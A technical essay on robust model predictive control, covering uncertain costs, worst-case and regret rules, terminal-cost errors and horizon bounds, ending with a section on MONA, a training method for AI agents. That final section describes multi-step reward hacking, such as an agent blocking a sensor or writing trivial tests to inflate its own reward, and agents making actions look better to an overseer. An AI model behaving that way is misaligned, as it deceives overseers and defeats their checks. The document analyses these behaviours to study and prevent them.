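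The uncertainty is now in a constraint, and engineers can tighten it like any other. Suppose J(u, θ) = a(u) + θb(u), where θ is a price, b(u) is the amount of electricity the plan uses, and the price is within r of the estimate θ̂. The constraint becomes

a(u) + θ̂b(u) + r|b(u)| ≤ t.

The last term on the left is a margin on the cost. Unlike a margin on the level, it can't make the planning problem infeasible, because t can always rise. It also affects which plan is chosen only if it differs between plans. Adding 0.2 to the cost of every plan raises t by 0.2 and leaves the choice unchanged, whereas taking 0.2 off the highest permitted level rules out some plans.

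**When the problem stays convex.** If J is convex in the plan for every θ, the problem is convex as long as the other constraints are, however J depends on θ and whatever the shape of Θ. This is because each θ permits a convex set of pairs (u, t), and the intersection of convex sets is convex. A linear model with a quadratic cost meets the condition on J if none of the uncertain weights can be negative. With a nonlinear model, J is usually not convex in the plan even when θ is known.

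A convex problem can still have infinitely many constraints, one for each θ. If J is linear or convex in θ and Θ is a polytope, the constraints are only needed at its vertices, because the highest cost always occurs at one of them. But when each price has its own interval, every added price doubles the number of vertices, so ten prices give 1,024. The same growth affects quadratic costs under model error. *Guaranteed Cost Approach for Robust Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems* (Massera, Terra and Wolf, 2016) avoids it by minimising an upper bound on the cost that holds for every permitted error.

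Linear programming duality also avoids listing the vertices. Suppose Θ = {θ : Aθ ≤ b} and the cost is θᵀq, where q contains the amount that the plan uses at each price. If the optimiser finds a vector λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ = q and bᵀλ ≤ t, then

θᵀq = (Aθ)ᵀλ ≤ bᵀλ ≤ t

for every θ in Θ. Duality guarantees that such a λ exists whenever the bound is true. The optimiser can therefore search for λ together with the plan, and λ has only one entry for each face of Θ, which makes 20 for the ten prices.

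*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Worst-Case Cost* (Parsi, Iannelli and colleagues, 2019) uses duality in this way for a system with an uncertain model and obtains a standard quadratic program. It bounds the tracking error at each step separately and sums the squares. This can overstate the worst case, since a different model may be the worst at each step even though a single model describes the plant throughout.

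If J is not convex in θ, its worst value can lie inside Θ, so checking only the vertices can miss it. Zagorowska and colleagues start with a short list of scenarios and find the best plan for it. They then search all of Θ for the worst scenario for this plan, add it to the list and plan again, until no scenario breaks a limit or raises J above t. They tested this on heating and cooling a building over 48 hours, with uncertain physical constants, weather and internal heat. The procedure needed 101 scenarios, compared with 2⁵⁹⁰ possible combinations of extreme values. It converges to the true worst case only if each search finds the global maximum. Their solver could guarantee only local maxima, so they also checked the result against random scenarios.

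### Worst case, average or regret

Minimizing the worst-case cost is only one sensible rule. Suppose a plant can run in two ways, and the price of electricity, θ, is between 1 and 3 per unit. Plan 1 uses 2 units of electricity and has other costs of 1. Plan 2 uses half a unit and has other costs of 4.5.

| | Cost at θ = 1 | Cost at θ = 3 | Highest cost | Equal-weight average | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
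| Plan 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for the same θ. Plan 1 has a regret of 7 − 6 = 1 at the high price, and plan 2 has a regret of 5 − 3 = 2 at the low price. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest regret, therefore selects plan 1. The average also selects plan 1, but the worst-case rule selects plan 2.

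The worst-case rule guarantees the owner a cost of no more than 6 under plan 2, as long as the price stays in its range. This is useful if a cost of 7 would exhaust the budget. The rule also needs no probabilities, but it would choose plan 2 even if the low price were almost certain.

Costs that no plan can change also affect the worst-case rule. Suppose the low price comes with an unavoidable fee of 5. Plan 1 now costs 8 at the low price and 7 otherwise, while plan 2 costs 10 at the low price and 6 otherwise, so the worst-case rule switches to plan 1. Because the fee adds the same amount to both plans, the average and regret rules keep their original choices.

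Using the average suits an owner who faces a new price every day and cares about the yearly bill. It requires probabilities, but they can be rough, because plan 1 has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of the high price is below two-thirds. The argument for averaging is weaker if θ is fixed but unknown, such as the true importance of a goal. The daily cost is then always 3 or always 7, so the error does not even out over time.

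Minimax regret limits what the owner can lose by not knowing θ. It fits the same form as before,

minimise r subject to J(u, θ) − J*(θ) ≤ r for every θ in Θ,

where J*(θ) is the lowest cost that any plan achieves at that θ. This stays convex in the plan if J is, although J* takes a separate optimisation for each θ.

The weakness of minimax regret is that its choice between two plans can depend on a third that it would never select. If we add a plan that costs 10 at the low price and 4 at the high one, the largest regrets become 3 for plan 1, 2 for plan 2 and 7 for the new plan, so the rule switches from plan 1 to plan 2. The rule also puts no upper limit on the cost itself.

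Lucia (2025), in *Multi-stage robust nonlinear model predictive control*, lists the choice of objective first among four main challenges of robust MPC. Parsi and colleagues provide some evidence on how this choice affects control in practice, though in their study the model was uncertain, not the cost function. They drew 200 random systems and had two controllers follow four reference signals. Both controllers kept within the limits for every model that fitted the data, but the first minimised the cost under a central model and the second minimised the worst-case cost. The table shows how much larger or smaller the second controller's tracking errors were than the first's.

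| Reference signal | Change in mean error | Change in largest error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp and sawtooth | −10% | −25% |
| Ramp and step | −6% | −17% |
| Sine wave | −8% | −18% |
| Step | +7% | −1% |

The worst-case objective reduced the largest error in every case, as expected, and also reduced the mean error in three. The model had twelve unknown coefficients, and the centre of the set of their possible values can be far from the true system. For the step signal, which changes abruptly, the worst-case objective increased the mean error by about 7%. Parsi and colleagues also note that worst-case controllers generally use smaller actions, which provide less information about the system.

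### Learning the cost while the plant runs

All these rules sacrifice less performance when Θ is smaller, and data from the plant can shrink Θ. How much a controller can learn depends on whether the unknown parameters are in the dynamics or the cost function.

In *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control*, Degner, Soloperto and colleagues (2024) assume that the cost function is known but the dynamics contain unknown parameters, so the lowest-cost way to run the plant is also unknown. For each plan, their controller enforces the limits on a tube of predictions that allows for every permitted parameter and disturbance. It calculates the cost on a single path predicted with the current parameter estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction that reduces the latest prediction error and looks for the best steady state under the new estimate.

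The theory bounds the total excess cost over T steps, compared with staying at the optimised steady state. The part of the bound due to the initial parameter error grows as √T, so its contribution to the average cost per step falls as 1/√T. Disturbances of constant size add an amount to the average bound that is proportional to their size and does not shrink as T grows. If the disturbances die out and the parameters drift by only a finite total amount, the long-run average cost is no higher than the cost at the optimised steady state. These results require known bounds on the parameters and disturbances, smooth enough dynamics and costs, and a steady state for every permitted parameter.

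In a simulated chemical reactor, the estimates of two parameters started 2% off from their true values. Once the controller began to adapt, its average cost approached that of a controller with the true parameters. The adaptive controller also did better than the best steady state, because this reactor produces more when its temperature and concentrations oscillate. When the parameters drifted over 3,000 steps, the two controllers performed almost identically after about 2,500 steps.

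This method can't learn a price, because a wrong price causes no error in the predicted state. *Varying Horizon Learning Economic MPC With Unknown Costs of Disturbed Nonlinear Systems* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the controller receives a noisy measurement of the cost itself after each step. The controller fits a regression model to these measurements and minimises the learned cost, which may change over time.

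A learned cost could steer the plant anywhere, so the usual stability proof, which relies on the optimal cost falling at every step, no longer works. Xiong and colleagues add a second, known cost, such as the squared distance from a chosen steady state. Each plan must keep this second cost below a bound that falls until the state is close to the steady state. The optimiser can use the learned cost only to choose among the plans that satisfy this constraint. If the disturbances are small enough, feasibility and convergence then hold however inaccurate the learned cost is, and a bad estimate only makes the plant more expensive to run.

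The owner still has to specify the steady state correctly, because the plant will converge to the neighbourhood of an incorrect one whatever the controller learns about the cost.

Xiong and colleagues also measured how much robustness raised the economic cost of running a simulated reactor, this time with a known cost function. Without margins, the controller had a violation rate of 50%. With margins, it stayed within the limits, and its average economic cost rose only from −0.8980 to −0.8978. The disturbances were at most 0.0001, so the margins could be small.

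### Learning the objective from preferences

Often nobody can measure the cost, but an operator can look at two runs of the plant and say which is better. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, turn such comparisons into an objective. They give each trajectory i a score σ(i), where lower is better, and model the probability that the operator prefers i to j as

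1 / (1 + exp(σ(i) − σ(j))).

They choose the parameters of σ that make the recorded answers most likely, with a small penalty on large parameters, and use σ as the cost in MPC. AI developers do something similar when they train language models on users' choices between responses.

The test system was three masses joined by springs. A computer generated the answers from a hidden quadratic cost. The last column shows how much higher the cost was with the resulting controller than with one that used the hidden weights.

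| Comparisons | Correct predictions for other pairs | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 83% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 36% |
| 60 | 94.8% | 11% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 23% |
| 400 | 99.4% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.3% |

A few hundred comparisons were enough, but the conditions were favourable because the answers contained no mistakes and σ had the same form as the hidden cost. The rows for 60 and 100 comparisons show that a function can predict preferences slightly better and still produce a controller with a higher cost.

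This was clearer in a second experiment, in which the computer chose the trajectory that settled sooner and, in a tie, the one with smaller actions. No quadratic cost can represent this rule exactly. After 20 comparisons, the learned function predicted 90.6% of the test pairs correctly, against 83.2% for random weights. But the masses took a median of 16 steps to settle with the learned function and 10 with random weights. This is probably because all the comparisons used trajectories from simple linear controllers, while the optimiser can choose any trajectory the system allows, including ones where the learned function is badly wrong. With 1,000 comparisons, the median for the learned function fell to 8 steps.

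Krupa and colleagues note that MPC with a learned objective of this general kind has no stability guarantee. A constraint on a known second cost, as in the method of Xiong and colleagues, might provide one. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) applies active learning to the same problem, with the algorithm choosing which pairs to ask about.

Krupa and colleagues use only the best estimate of the parameters, which leaves no margin for error. Engineers could instead keep every θ that agrees with the answers, as set-membership estimation does with measurements. In the electricity example, let θ now be the weight the owner gives electricity, and suppose the owner would accept 2 units of other costs to save 1 unit of electricity. Then θ is at least 2, so Θ shrinks from the range 1 to 3 to the range 2 to 3. Plan 1 now costs between 5 and 7 and plan 2 between 5.5 and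 6, and plan 2 is the best choice under all three rules.

People sometimes answer wrongly, though, and one wrong answer can permanently remove the true θ from the set. Comparisons also leave part of the cost undetermined, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Such constants can reverse the worst-case choice, as in the example of the unavoidable fee. Engineers therefore have to put learned costs on a common scale before applying the worst-case rule, for example by measuring every cost relative to the same reference plan.

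## Errors in the terminal cost and the choice of horizon

A controller that plans only a few steps ahead relies on the terminal cost F to account for the cost of all later steps. Engineers rarely know that cost exactly, so they approximate it, learn it from data or leave it out. The damage from a wrong F depends on how its error varies across the states where a plan can end, and on the horizon, called H from here on.

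### The loss in a single plan

Let V\*(x) be the lowest cost that any controller could achieve from state x onwards, and suppose that F is within ε of V\* wherever a plan can end. Let J(p) be the true cost of plan p, with V\* at its end, and Ĵ(p) the cost with F in its place. The two differ by at most ε. If the controller chooses p̂ and the best plan is p\*, then

J(p̂) ≤ Ĵ(p̂) + ε ≤ Ĵ(p\*) + ε ≤ J(p\*) + 2ε.

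The middle step holds because the controller picks the plan with the lowest Ĵ. The loss can come close to 2ε because F may be too low for one plan and too high for another. With ε = 1, the controller can choose a plan with a true cost of 4.9 and an estimated cost of 3.9 over a plan with a true cost of 3 and an estimated cost of 4.

An error that is the same everywhere does no harm. If F is too high by 100 at every state, the bound permits a loss of 200, but the cost of every plan rises by 100 and the controller makes the same choice as before. A better bound therefore uses differences between errors. Let e(p) be the error of F at the end of plan p, so that J(p) = Ĵ(p) − e(p). Then

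J(p̂) − J(p\*) ≤ e(p\*) − e(p̂).

The loss from errors in the terminal cost is at most the largest error minus the smallest, among the end states the controller can reach from its current state. The same holds for errors in an overseer's approval, so adding the same bonus to every action doesn't change which action scores best.

The offset has to apply to every plan, though. If one plan finishes the task before the horizon and so includes no terminal cost, an offset of 100 on all the others penalizes continuing, and the controller may finish too early.

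### Repeated planning

Small losses in each plan can add up to an infinite total loss. In the tank with F = 0 and a one-step horizon, the pump never runs, so the deviation adds to the cost at every step forever. Most bounds on the total loss therefore use a discount factor γ < 1 and multiply a cost k steps ahead by γᵏ. The terminal cost is then multiplied by γᴴ, and the loss in one plan is at most 2γᴴε.

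Suppose the controller carries out all H planned steps before it plans again. Each block of H steps adds a loss of at most 2γᴴε, and each block counts γᴴ times as much as the one before. The total loss is then at most

2γᴴε (1 + γᴴ + γ²ᴴ + …) = 2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ).

This bound appears in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which studies MPC with a learned terminal value. It assumes an exact model, an optimiser that always finds the best H-step plan, and an error of at most ε in the terminal value at every state. The paper states the bound for a controller that replans after every step, but the bound can fail for such a controller.

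Consider a machine that costs 1.6 for every step it runs. The controller can switch it off at any step at no cost. The machine then cools for one step and stays cold forever, also at no cost. The correct terminal cost is zero in every state, but F is −1 for a cooling machine and +1 for a cold one. Let γ = 0.9 and H = 2.

- Switching off now ends the plan with a cold machine, at a predicted cost of 0.81.
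- Waiting one step and then switching off ends it with a cooling machine, at a predicted cost of 1.6 − 0.81 = 0.79.

The controller faces the same choice at every step and waits each time, so the machine runs forever at a total discounted cost of 16. The published bound on the loss is only 8.53. A controller that carried out both planned steps would switch the machine off after one step and incur a loss of 1.6.

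With replanning at every step, the controller can lose 2γᴴε at each step instead of once per block, and the bound becomes 2γᴴε / (1 − γ). For the machine this is 16.2, so the example nearly reaches it. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 the two bounds are:

| Horizon | Replanning after H steps | Replanning after every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 6.97 |

A longer horizon helps in both cases, but less than the published formula implies. A controller that replans at every step needs a horizon of 28 to lower its bound to about 1.07.

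A good F can also make a short horizon sufficient. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid had to stand up from the floor. With a short horizon and no learned value, it quickly sat up but couldn't find the sequence of actions needed to stand. It stood up consistently once a learned value was added at the end of the same horizon.

### Overstating the terminal cost on purpose

These bounds treat errors in both directions alike, but in practice it is often safer for F to be too high than too low. The tank example again shows why, this time when the stage cost is x² + u², the horizon is one step, there is no disturbance, and the level is close enough to the middle that the pump's limit doesn't matter. The lowest possible total cost is about 1.618x². If the controller uses F(x) = qx², it moves the level from x to x/(1 + q) at each step, and the total cost is x²(1 + 2q + 2q²)/(2q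 + q²).

| F compared with the true cost | Total cost above the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| One tenth | 143% |
| Half | 6.8% |
| Double | 3.6% |
| Ten times | 17% |

If F is too low, the controller keeps putting off correcting the deviation. If F is too high, the pump works harder than it should, but even an infinite F only makes it remove the whole deviation in one step, with a cost 24% above the optimum.

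Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control*, prove a similar result for linear systems with quadratic costs. For any terminal cost, they derive a bound that reduces in a special case to the classical 2γᴴε / (1 − γ), with the contraction rate of the controlled system in place of γ. If F also satisfies the descent condition, which makes it at least as high as V\*, the bound no longer needs the division by one minus that rate. For the tank with F doubled, this tighter bound on the loss is 0.236x², and the actual loss is 0.059x². Each extra step of horizon multiplies the bound by 0.146. They also show that the loss is at most proportional to the square of the error in F, so small errors cause little loss in smooth problems like this one. The machine did much worse because its controller had to choose between separate options.

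Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, avoid designing a terminal cost or terminal set by deliberately inflating the costs at the end of the horizon. Their controller plans H ordinary steps and then a tail of M more, whose stage costs it multiplies by a factor λ ≥ 1. The tail acts as a terminal cost F(x) = λV_M(x), where V_M(x) is the lowest cost over M steps from x.

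Without λ, the tail would understate the future because it stops after M steps. Perez and colleagues assume that, in a region around the target, V_M falls at each step by at least a fraction a of the stage cost. The descent condition requires the whole stage cost, and multiplying by λ ≥ 1/a makes up the difference. Let V(x; λ) be the lowest cost of the whole plan of H + M steps. Then

closed-loop cost ≤ V(x; λ) ≤ λV(x; 1) ≤ λV\*(x).

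The first inequality comes from adding up the descent over all steps. The second holds because multiplying every stage cost by λ, instead of only those in the tail, can't lower the total. The third holds because the minimum cost over H + M steps, with no terminal cost, can't exceed the cost of the best infinite path.

In the controller, λ multiplies only the stage costs of the last M predicted steps, whereas in the guarantee it multiplies the best possible total cost. The guarantee requires an exact model and a starting state inside a region that the paper defines. In an example with H = 10, M = 6 and two state variables, the fraction a is 0.7608. The smallest permitted λ is therefore 1.3144, which guarantees a total cost at most 31.44% above the optimum.

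A larger λ penalizes plans that end far from the target more heavily, which enlarges the region where the guarantee holds. Perez and colleagues plot this region for values of λ up to 10,000. Inflating the terminal cost this much provides a margin for stability but not for performance. The cost guarantee at λ = 10,000 is almost worthless because it allows 10,000 times the optimal cost, although the actual cost may be far lower.

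Inflating F by a factor λ corrects a systematic understatement but magnifies every other error, so it doesn't help if F ranks the end states wrongly. Suppose plan A's steps cost 1 less than plan B's, and both plans end in equally good states, but F wrongly favours B's end state by 0.8. Without inflation, the controller still chooses A. With λ = 2, the error grows to 1.6 and the controller switches to B.

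*Plan Online, Learn Offline* learns several value functions and deliberately combines them so that states where they disagree get a higher estimated value. This steers the controller toward states whose values are uncertain, which is useful for exploring in simulation but is the opposite of what a safety margin does.

### When the model is wrong too

A longer horizon always lowers these bounds on the loss if the model is exact, but it may not if the model is wrong, because predictions further ahead are less reliable. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that includes both effects. They assume that the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most α in total, that each stage cost is wrong by at most α, and that the learned terminal cost is wrong by at most ε.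 Let c be the range of the stage costs and v the range of the total cost. Their bound is the sum of four terms, shown here with rounded values for γ = 0.9, ε = 1, α = 0.01, c = 1 and v = 10.

| Source of the loss | Formula | H = 1 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 | H = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong states during the plan | αHc · γ(1 − γᴴ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᴴ)) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.31 | 2.69 |
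| Wrong state at the end | αHv · γᴴ / (1 − γᴴ) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Wrong stage costs | 2α / (1 − γ) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong terminal cost | 2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ) | 18.00 | 2.88 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 19.10 | 4.18 | 2.65 | 2.42 | 3.11 |

The factor αH appears because each predicted step can add another α to the error in the probabilities. The second row falls as the horizon grows, because the end of the plan counts for less, but the sum of the first two rows rises.

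Stage-cost errors accumulate within a plan, contributing up to α at H = 1 and up to α(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) at longer horizons. But their total over the whole run is the same for every H, because each step the controller takes has one wrong stage cost, however the steps are grouped into plans.

In this example, the bound is lowest at H = 15. The best horizon drops to 6 with a model ten times worse (α = 0.1) and rises to 32 with one ten times better. So the more accurate the model is relative to F, the further ahead the controller should look.

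These numbers are only a rough guide. With stage costs between 0 and 1, no controller's loss can exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative at H = 1, and at every horizon when α = 0.1. Like the bound in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, this bound has 1 − γᴴ in its denominator, so it fits a controller that carries out all H steps before replanning.

Bhardwaj and colleagues add that α and ε are usually unknown, so nobody can calculate the best horizon. They instead average the predictions for all horizons from 0 to H, using a weighting factor between 0 and 1. The closer the factor is to 1, the more the average relies on the model rather than the learned cost. They reduce the factor during training as the learned cost improves.

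In 2020 they tested this on simulated tasks, including a cart that swings up a pole, an arm that inserts a peg and a robot hand that turns a pen. They deliberately gave the controller a wrong model. In the cart task, for example, they set the masses too low, so the planned pushes were too weak. They reported that the method performed comparably to MPC with the true dynamics, even when the model was badly wrong, and needed less data than model-free reinforcement learning.

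### Controllers without a margin

Certainty-equivalence MPC uses the best estimate of the model as if it were exact, with no tube and no inflated cost. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, work out how large a parameter error it tolerates in a nonlinear system with limits on the actions. They assume that the parameters don't affect where the target is, which excludes constant disturbances such as the leak into the tank.

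Their argument repairs the descent of the optimal cost V. With an exact model and an infinite horizon, V falls at each step by the full stage cost. A finite horizon without a terminal cost can take away a fraction h of this fall, and the model error can take away another fraction m. If h + m < 1, V still falls at every step and the real system converges to the target. Its total cost is then at most

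(1 + b) / (1 − h − m)

times the cost of the best controller that knows the true model, where b bounds the relative effect of the model error on the planned cost. If h, m and b are all 0.1, for example, the cost is at most 37.5% above the optimum.

As the horizon grows, h falls roughly as 1/H. How m changes depends on the system's Lipschitz constant L, which measures how fast the system can drive two states apart. m stays bounded if L is below 1, can grow in proportion to H if L is 1, and can grow like L²ᴴ if L is above 1. For the system that doubles its deviation, L is 2, so m can grow fourfold with each extra step. This bound, too, is therefore often lowest at an intermediate horizon, which Liu and colleagues suggest only as a coarse starting point for tuning. In their simulations of a system with two state variables, the bound held but was well above the true cost.

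*Learning to Control Switching Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Operator Regression* (Caldarelli, Kachaiev and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without model error, the relative loss falls exponentially as the horizon grows. If the controller can always keep the total future cost within twice the current stage cost, the paper's formula gives a loss of at most 14% for a horizon of five steps and 0.4% for ten. A learned model adds separate terms to the bound, which shrink with more data. In simulations of an oscillator with a learned model, a longer horizon improved performance.

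The L²ᴴ growth comes partly from the method of proof, which follows an error through the plan but ignores how feedback would correct it. Tubes computed without feedback grow too large for the same reason. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves that stability counteracts the accumulation of model error. For nonlinear systems with quadratic stage costs, it obtains robustness bounds that hold for all horizons at once. The best horizon is therefore not always an intermediate one, and a longer horizon is worth testing before ruling it out.

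#### How small is small enough

Liu and colleagues leave out limits on the state. They explain that prediction errors can compound without bound, and that state limits generally require a tube or some other tightening.

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, avoid hard state limits differently, by replacing them with penalties that apply only when the limits can't be met. They also assume continuous dynamics and costs, the usual terminal conditions, and a terminal set of the form F(x) ≤ τ. They then prove that, for any region in which the planned cost is bounded, there is some δ > 0 such that if the disturbances and measurement errors stay below δ, the state never leaves the region and converges to a neighbourhood of the target. This neighbourhood shrinks as the disturbances and errors do.

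The proof relies on the terminal controller moving states on the edge of T strictly inside it. A small error moves the end of the old plan slightly, but after one more step under the terminal controller it is still in T. The optimiser doesn't have to find the best plan, as long as it never does worse than the shifted old one. However, the theorem only guarantees that δ exists, and δ may be far smaller than the disturbances in a real plant.

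#### When no error is small enough

Sometimes there is no such δ. According to Allan and colleagues, MPC for linear systems with quadratic costs and linear constraints is robust. But *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) presents nonlinear controllers that are stable with an exact model and unstable under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier paper from the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces such failures to state constraints, or to terminal constraints combined with a short horizon. The controller may give no warning of the failure, because the planning problem can stay feasible throughout.

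The descent argument can fail when V is discontinuous. If V is continuous, a tiny disturbance raises it only a little, so it still falls overall. But a state limit can make V jump, for example where the limit rules out a short route to the target. Even an arbitrarily small disturbance can then push the state across the jump and cancel the last step's progress, and this can happen repeatedly.

A jump doesn't always make the controller fragile. Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, discusses a system with two state variables and one action,

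x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³.

The control u must be negative when both variables are positive, and positive when both are negative. A continuous control law would pass through u = 0 somewhere in between, and there the state would stop short of the target. Any controller that works must therefore be discontinuous. If every plan has to end exactly at the target, the shortest horizon that works from every state is three steps, and both the action and V are discontinuous. Yet MPC for this system is robust with a horizon of four or more steps, a terminal cost and no terminal constraint.

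Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, attributes the fragility of conventional MPC mostly to state constraints and advises engineers to design controllers for robustness instead of hoping they will be robust by default.

In obstacle avoidance, for example, a vehicle may be driving straight at an obstacle that it can pass on either side. The best plan is to pass on whichever side of the centre line the vehicle is already on. Measurement noise larger than the sideways distance the vehicle covers between measurements can reverse this choice at every step, so that the vehicle keeps heading for the obstacle. Sampling more often makes this worse, because the vehicle covers less distance between measurements. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, in *Hybrid MPC*, observe that the tolerable noise necessarily shrinks to zero as the sampling period does, and propose two modifications of standard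 MPC to make it more robust.

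## Training an agent on a few steps plus an overseer's estimate of the rest

Engineers give a short plan a terminal cost because a computer can't optimise an endless one. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues presented in July 2025, has a similar structure for a different reason. It trains an AI agent on the reward for one step at a time plus approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much that step improves future prospects. Control engineers would usually prefer a longer horizon, but MONA keeps it short so that training doesn't reinforce long strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

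### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning lets an agent act, scores what it does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Let r(i) be the immediate reward for the action at step i, and let T be the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr(T),

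where the discount factor γ is at most 1. An early action gets credit for every later reward it makes possible, which is how the agent learns to plan ahead.

An agent can also learn multi-step reward hacking this way. Farquhar and colleagues define this as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might first block a sensor, which earns nothing, and later collect a reward that the sensor would have prevented. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action scores well by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user.

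Under MONA, the agent maximises only

r(i) + q(i),

where q(i) is the approval for that action. The agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can reward a useful first step before it pays off. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues call this foresight via reward. Ordinary training adds foresight via optimisation, which comes from crediting an action with later rewards. Without it, training gives the agent no reason to learn a long strategy unless the individual steps look useful to the overseer.

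Approval can come from human ratings, from a model that predicts them, or from a research team that spends weeks studying the likely consequences of an action. It must not depend on what happens after the agent acts, because approval based on outcomes can reintroduce multi-step hacking.

The method assumes that a single action is easier to judge than a long sequence, and that a hack that fits into one step is less dangerous than one that takes many. Developers can make both assumptions more plausible by choosing small steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm in a single step. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

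Training with MONA reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would have given the move low approval, so MONA would probably not have taught an agent to play it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacks could do only limited harm.

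### The incentive that disappears

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. A rater gives any set of correct tests a reward of 0.1. The agent's reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The program would pass 70% of a varied set of tests, but it would pass all of them if the agent wrote ten copies of one trivial test.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
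| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training credits the first step with the total reward, which favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by writing trivial tests, but it also has no reason to avoid them unless the overseer approves of variety.

Farquhar and colleagues state the general result using a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from actions to states and from states to rewards. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. In a diagram with one decision, the agent can have this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts for that action.

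Under ordinary training there is a path to every later reward:

a(i) → s(i) → s(i+1) → … → s(j) → r(j).

Here a(i) is the action and s(i) is the state it affects directly. Without MONA, the agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, including the state of any sensor that measures its success. Under MONA, only the rewards r(i) and q(i) count for a(i), and both depend on s(i). Later rewards still occur, but no arrow leads from them to anything that counts for a(i), so the control incentive covers only s(i), r(i) and q(i).

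Approval is one of the three remaining quantities, so the agent still gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is correct. If the overseer waits to see the results before scoring, the correct diagram has another arrow, from later states to approval, and the incentive returns.

Even if the diagram is correct, the theorem covers only what training rewards, not what the agent will do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that each step towards a harmful result might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also acquire its own goal during training and take an action that commits it to pursuing that goal later. Training would not reward this action for its later effects, but it might not remove the tendency to take it.

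The theorem gives only a yes or no for each quantity. The tube theorems relate the size of a disturbance to the size of the margin, but a causal diagram does not show how much harm an error of a given size in the approval can do.

### Optimising more than one step

MONA has a horizon of one. Farquhar and colleagues also describe versions between MONA and ordinary training, in which the horizon M sets how many steps the agent optimises. In the main text of their paper they write the objective as

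r(i) + γr(i+1) + … + γᴹr(i+M) + q(i+M+1).

The indices don't fit the one-step objective. This sum has M + 1 immediate rewards, and its approval is for the action after the last of them. With M = 0 it becomes r(i) + q(i+1), so the overseer would score the next action instead of the current one. No value of M gives r(i) + q(i). The appendix and the experiments count differently, with M = 1 for MONA. A formula that fits this count is

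r(i) + γr(i+1) + … + γᴹ⁻¹r(i+M−1) + γᴹ⁻¹q(i+M−1).

It has M immediate rewards, and the approval for the last action stands for everything after it.

The gridworld experiment used another variant, which adds approval to the reward at each of the M steps. Whether this makes a difference depends on what approval measures. Let g(s) be the overseer's estimate of all future reward from state s. If approval is the improvement γg(s(i+1)) − g(s(i)), the intermediate estimates cancel, and the discounted approvals over M steps add up to

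γᴹg(s(i+M)) − g(s(i)).

The second term is the same for every plan, so this is equivalent to using one estimate at the end. But if approval is γg(s(i+1)) alone, the sum counts the same expected success several times.

Suppose an agent is one push away from a reward of 1, with γ = 1. Pushing now earns 1. Waiting for one step earns approval of 1, because the agent can still get the reward, and pushing at the next step earns another 1. With a horizon of two steps, the agent therefore prefers to wait, and it can make the same choice at every step. With a horizon of one step, the two kinds of approval differ only by g(s(i)), which the action can't change, so they lead to the same choice.

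Farquhar and colleagues define approval as an improvement, but describe the gridworld's approval as a good policy's value function plus noise. If the experiment used these values directly, repeated counting may partly explain their results at longer horizons.

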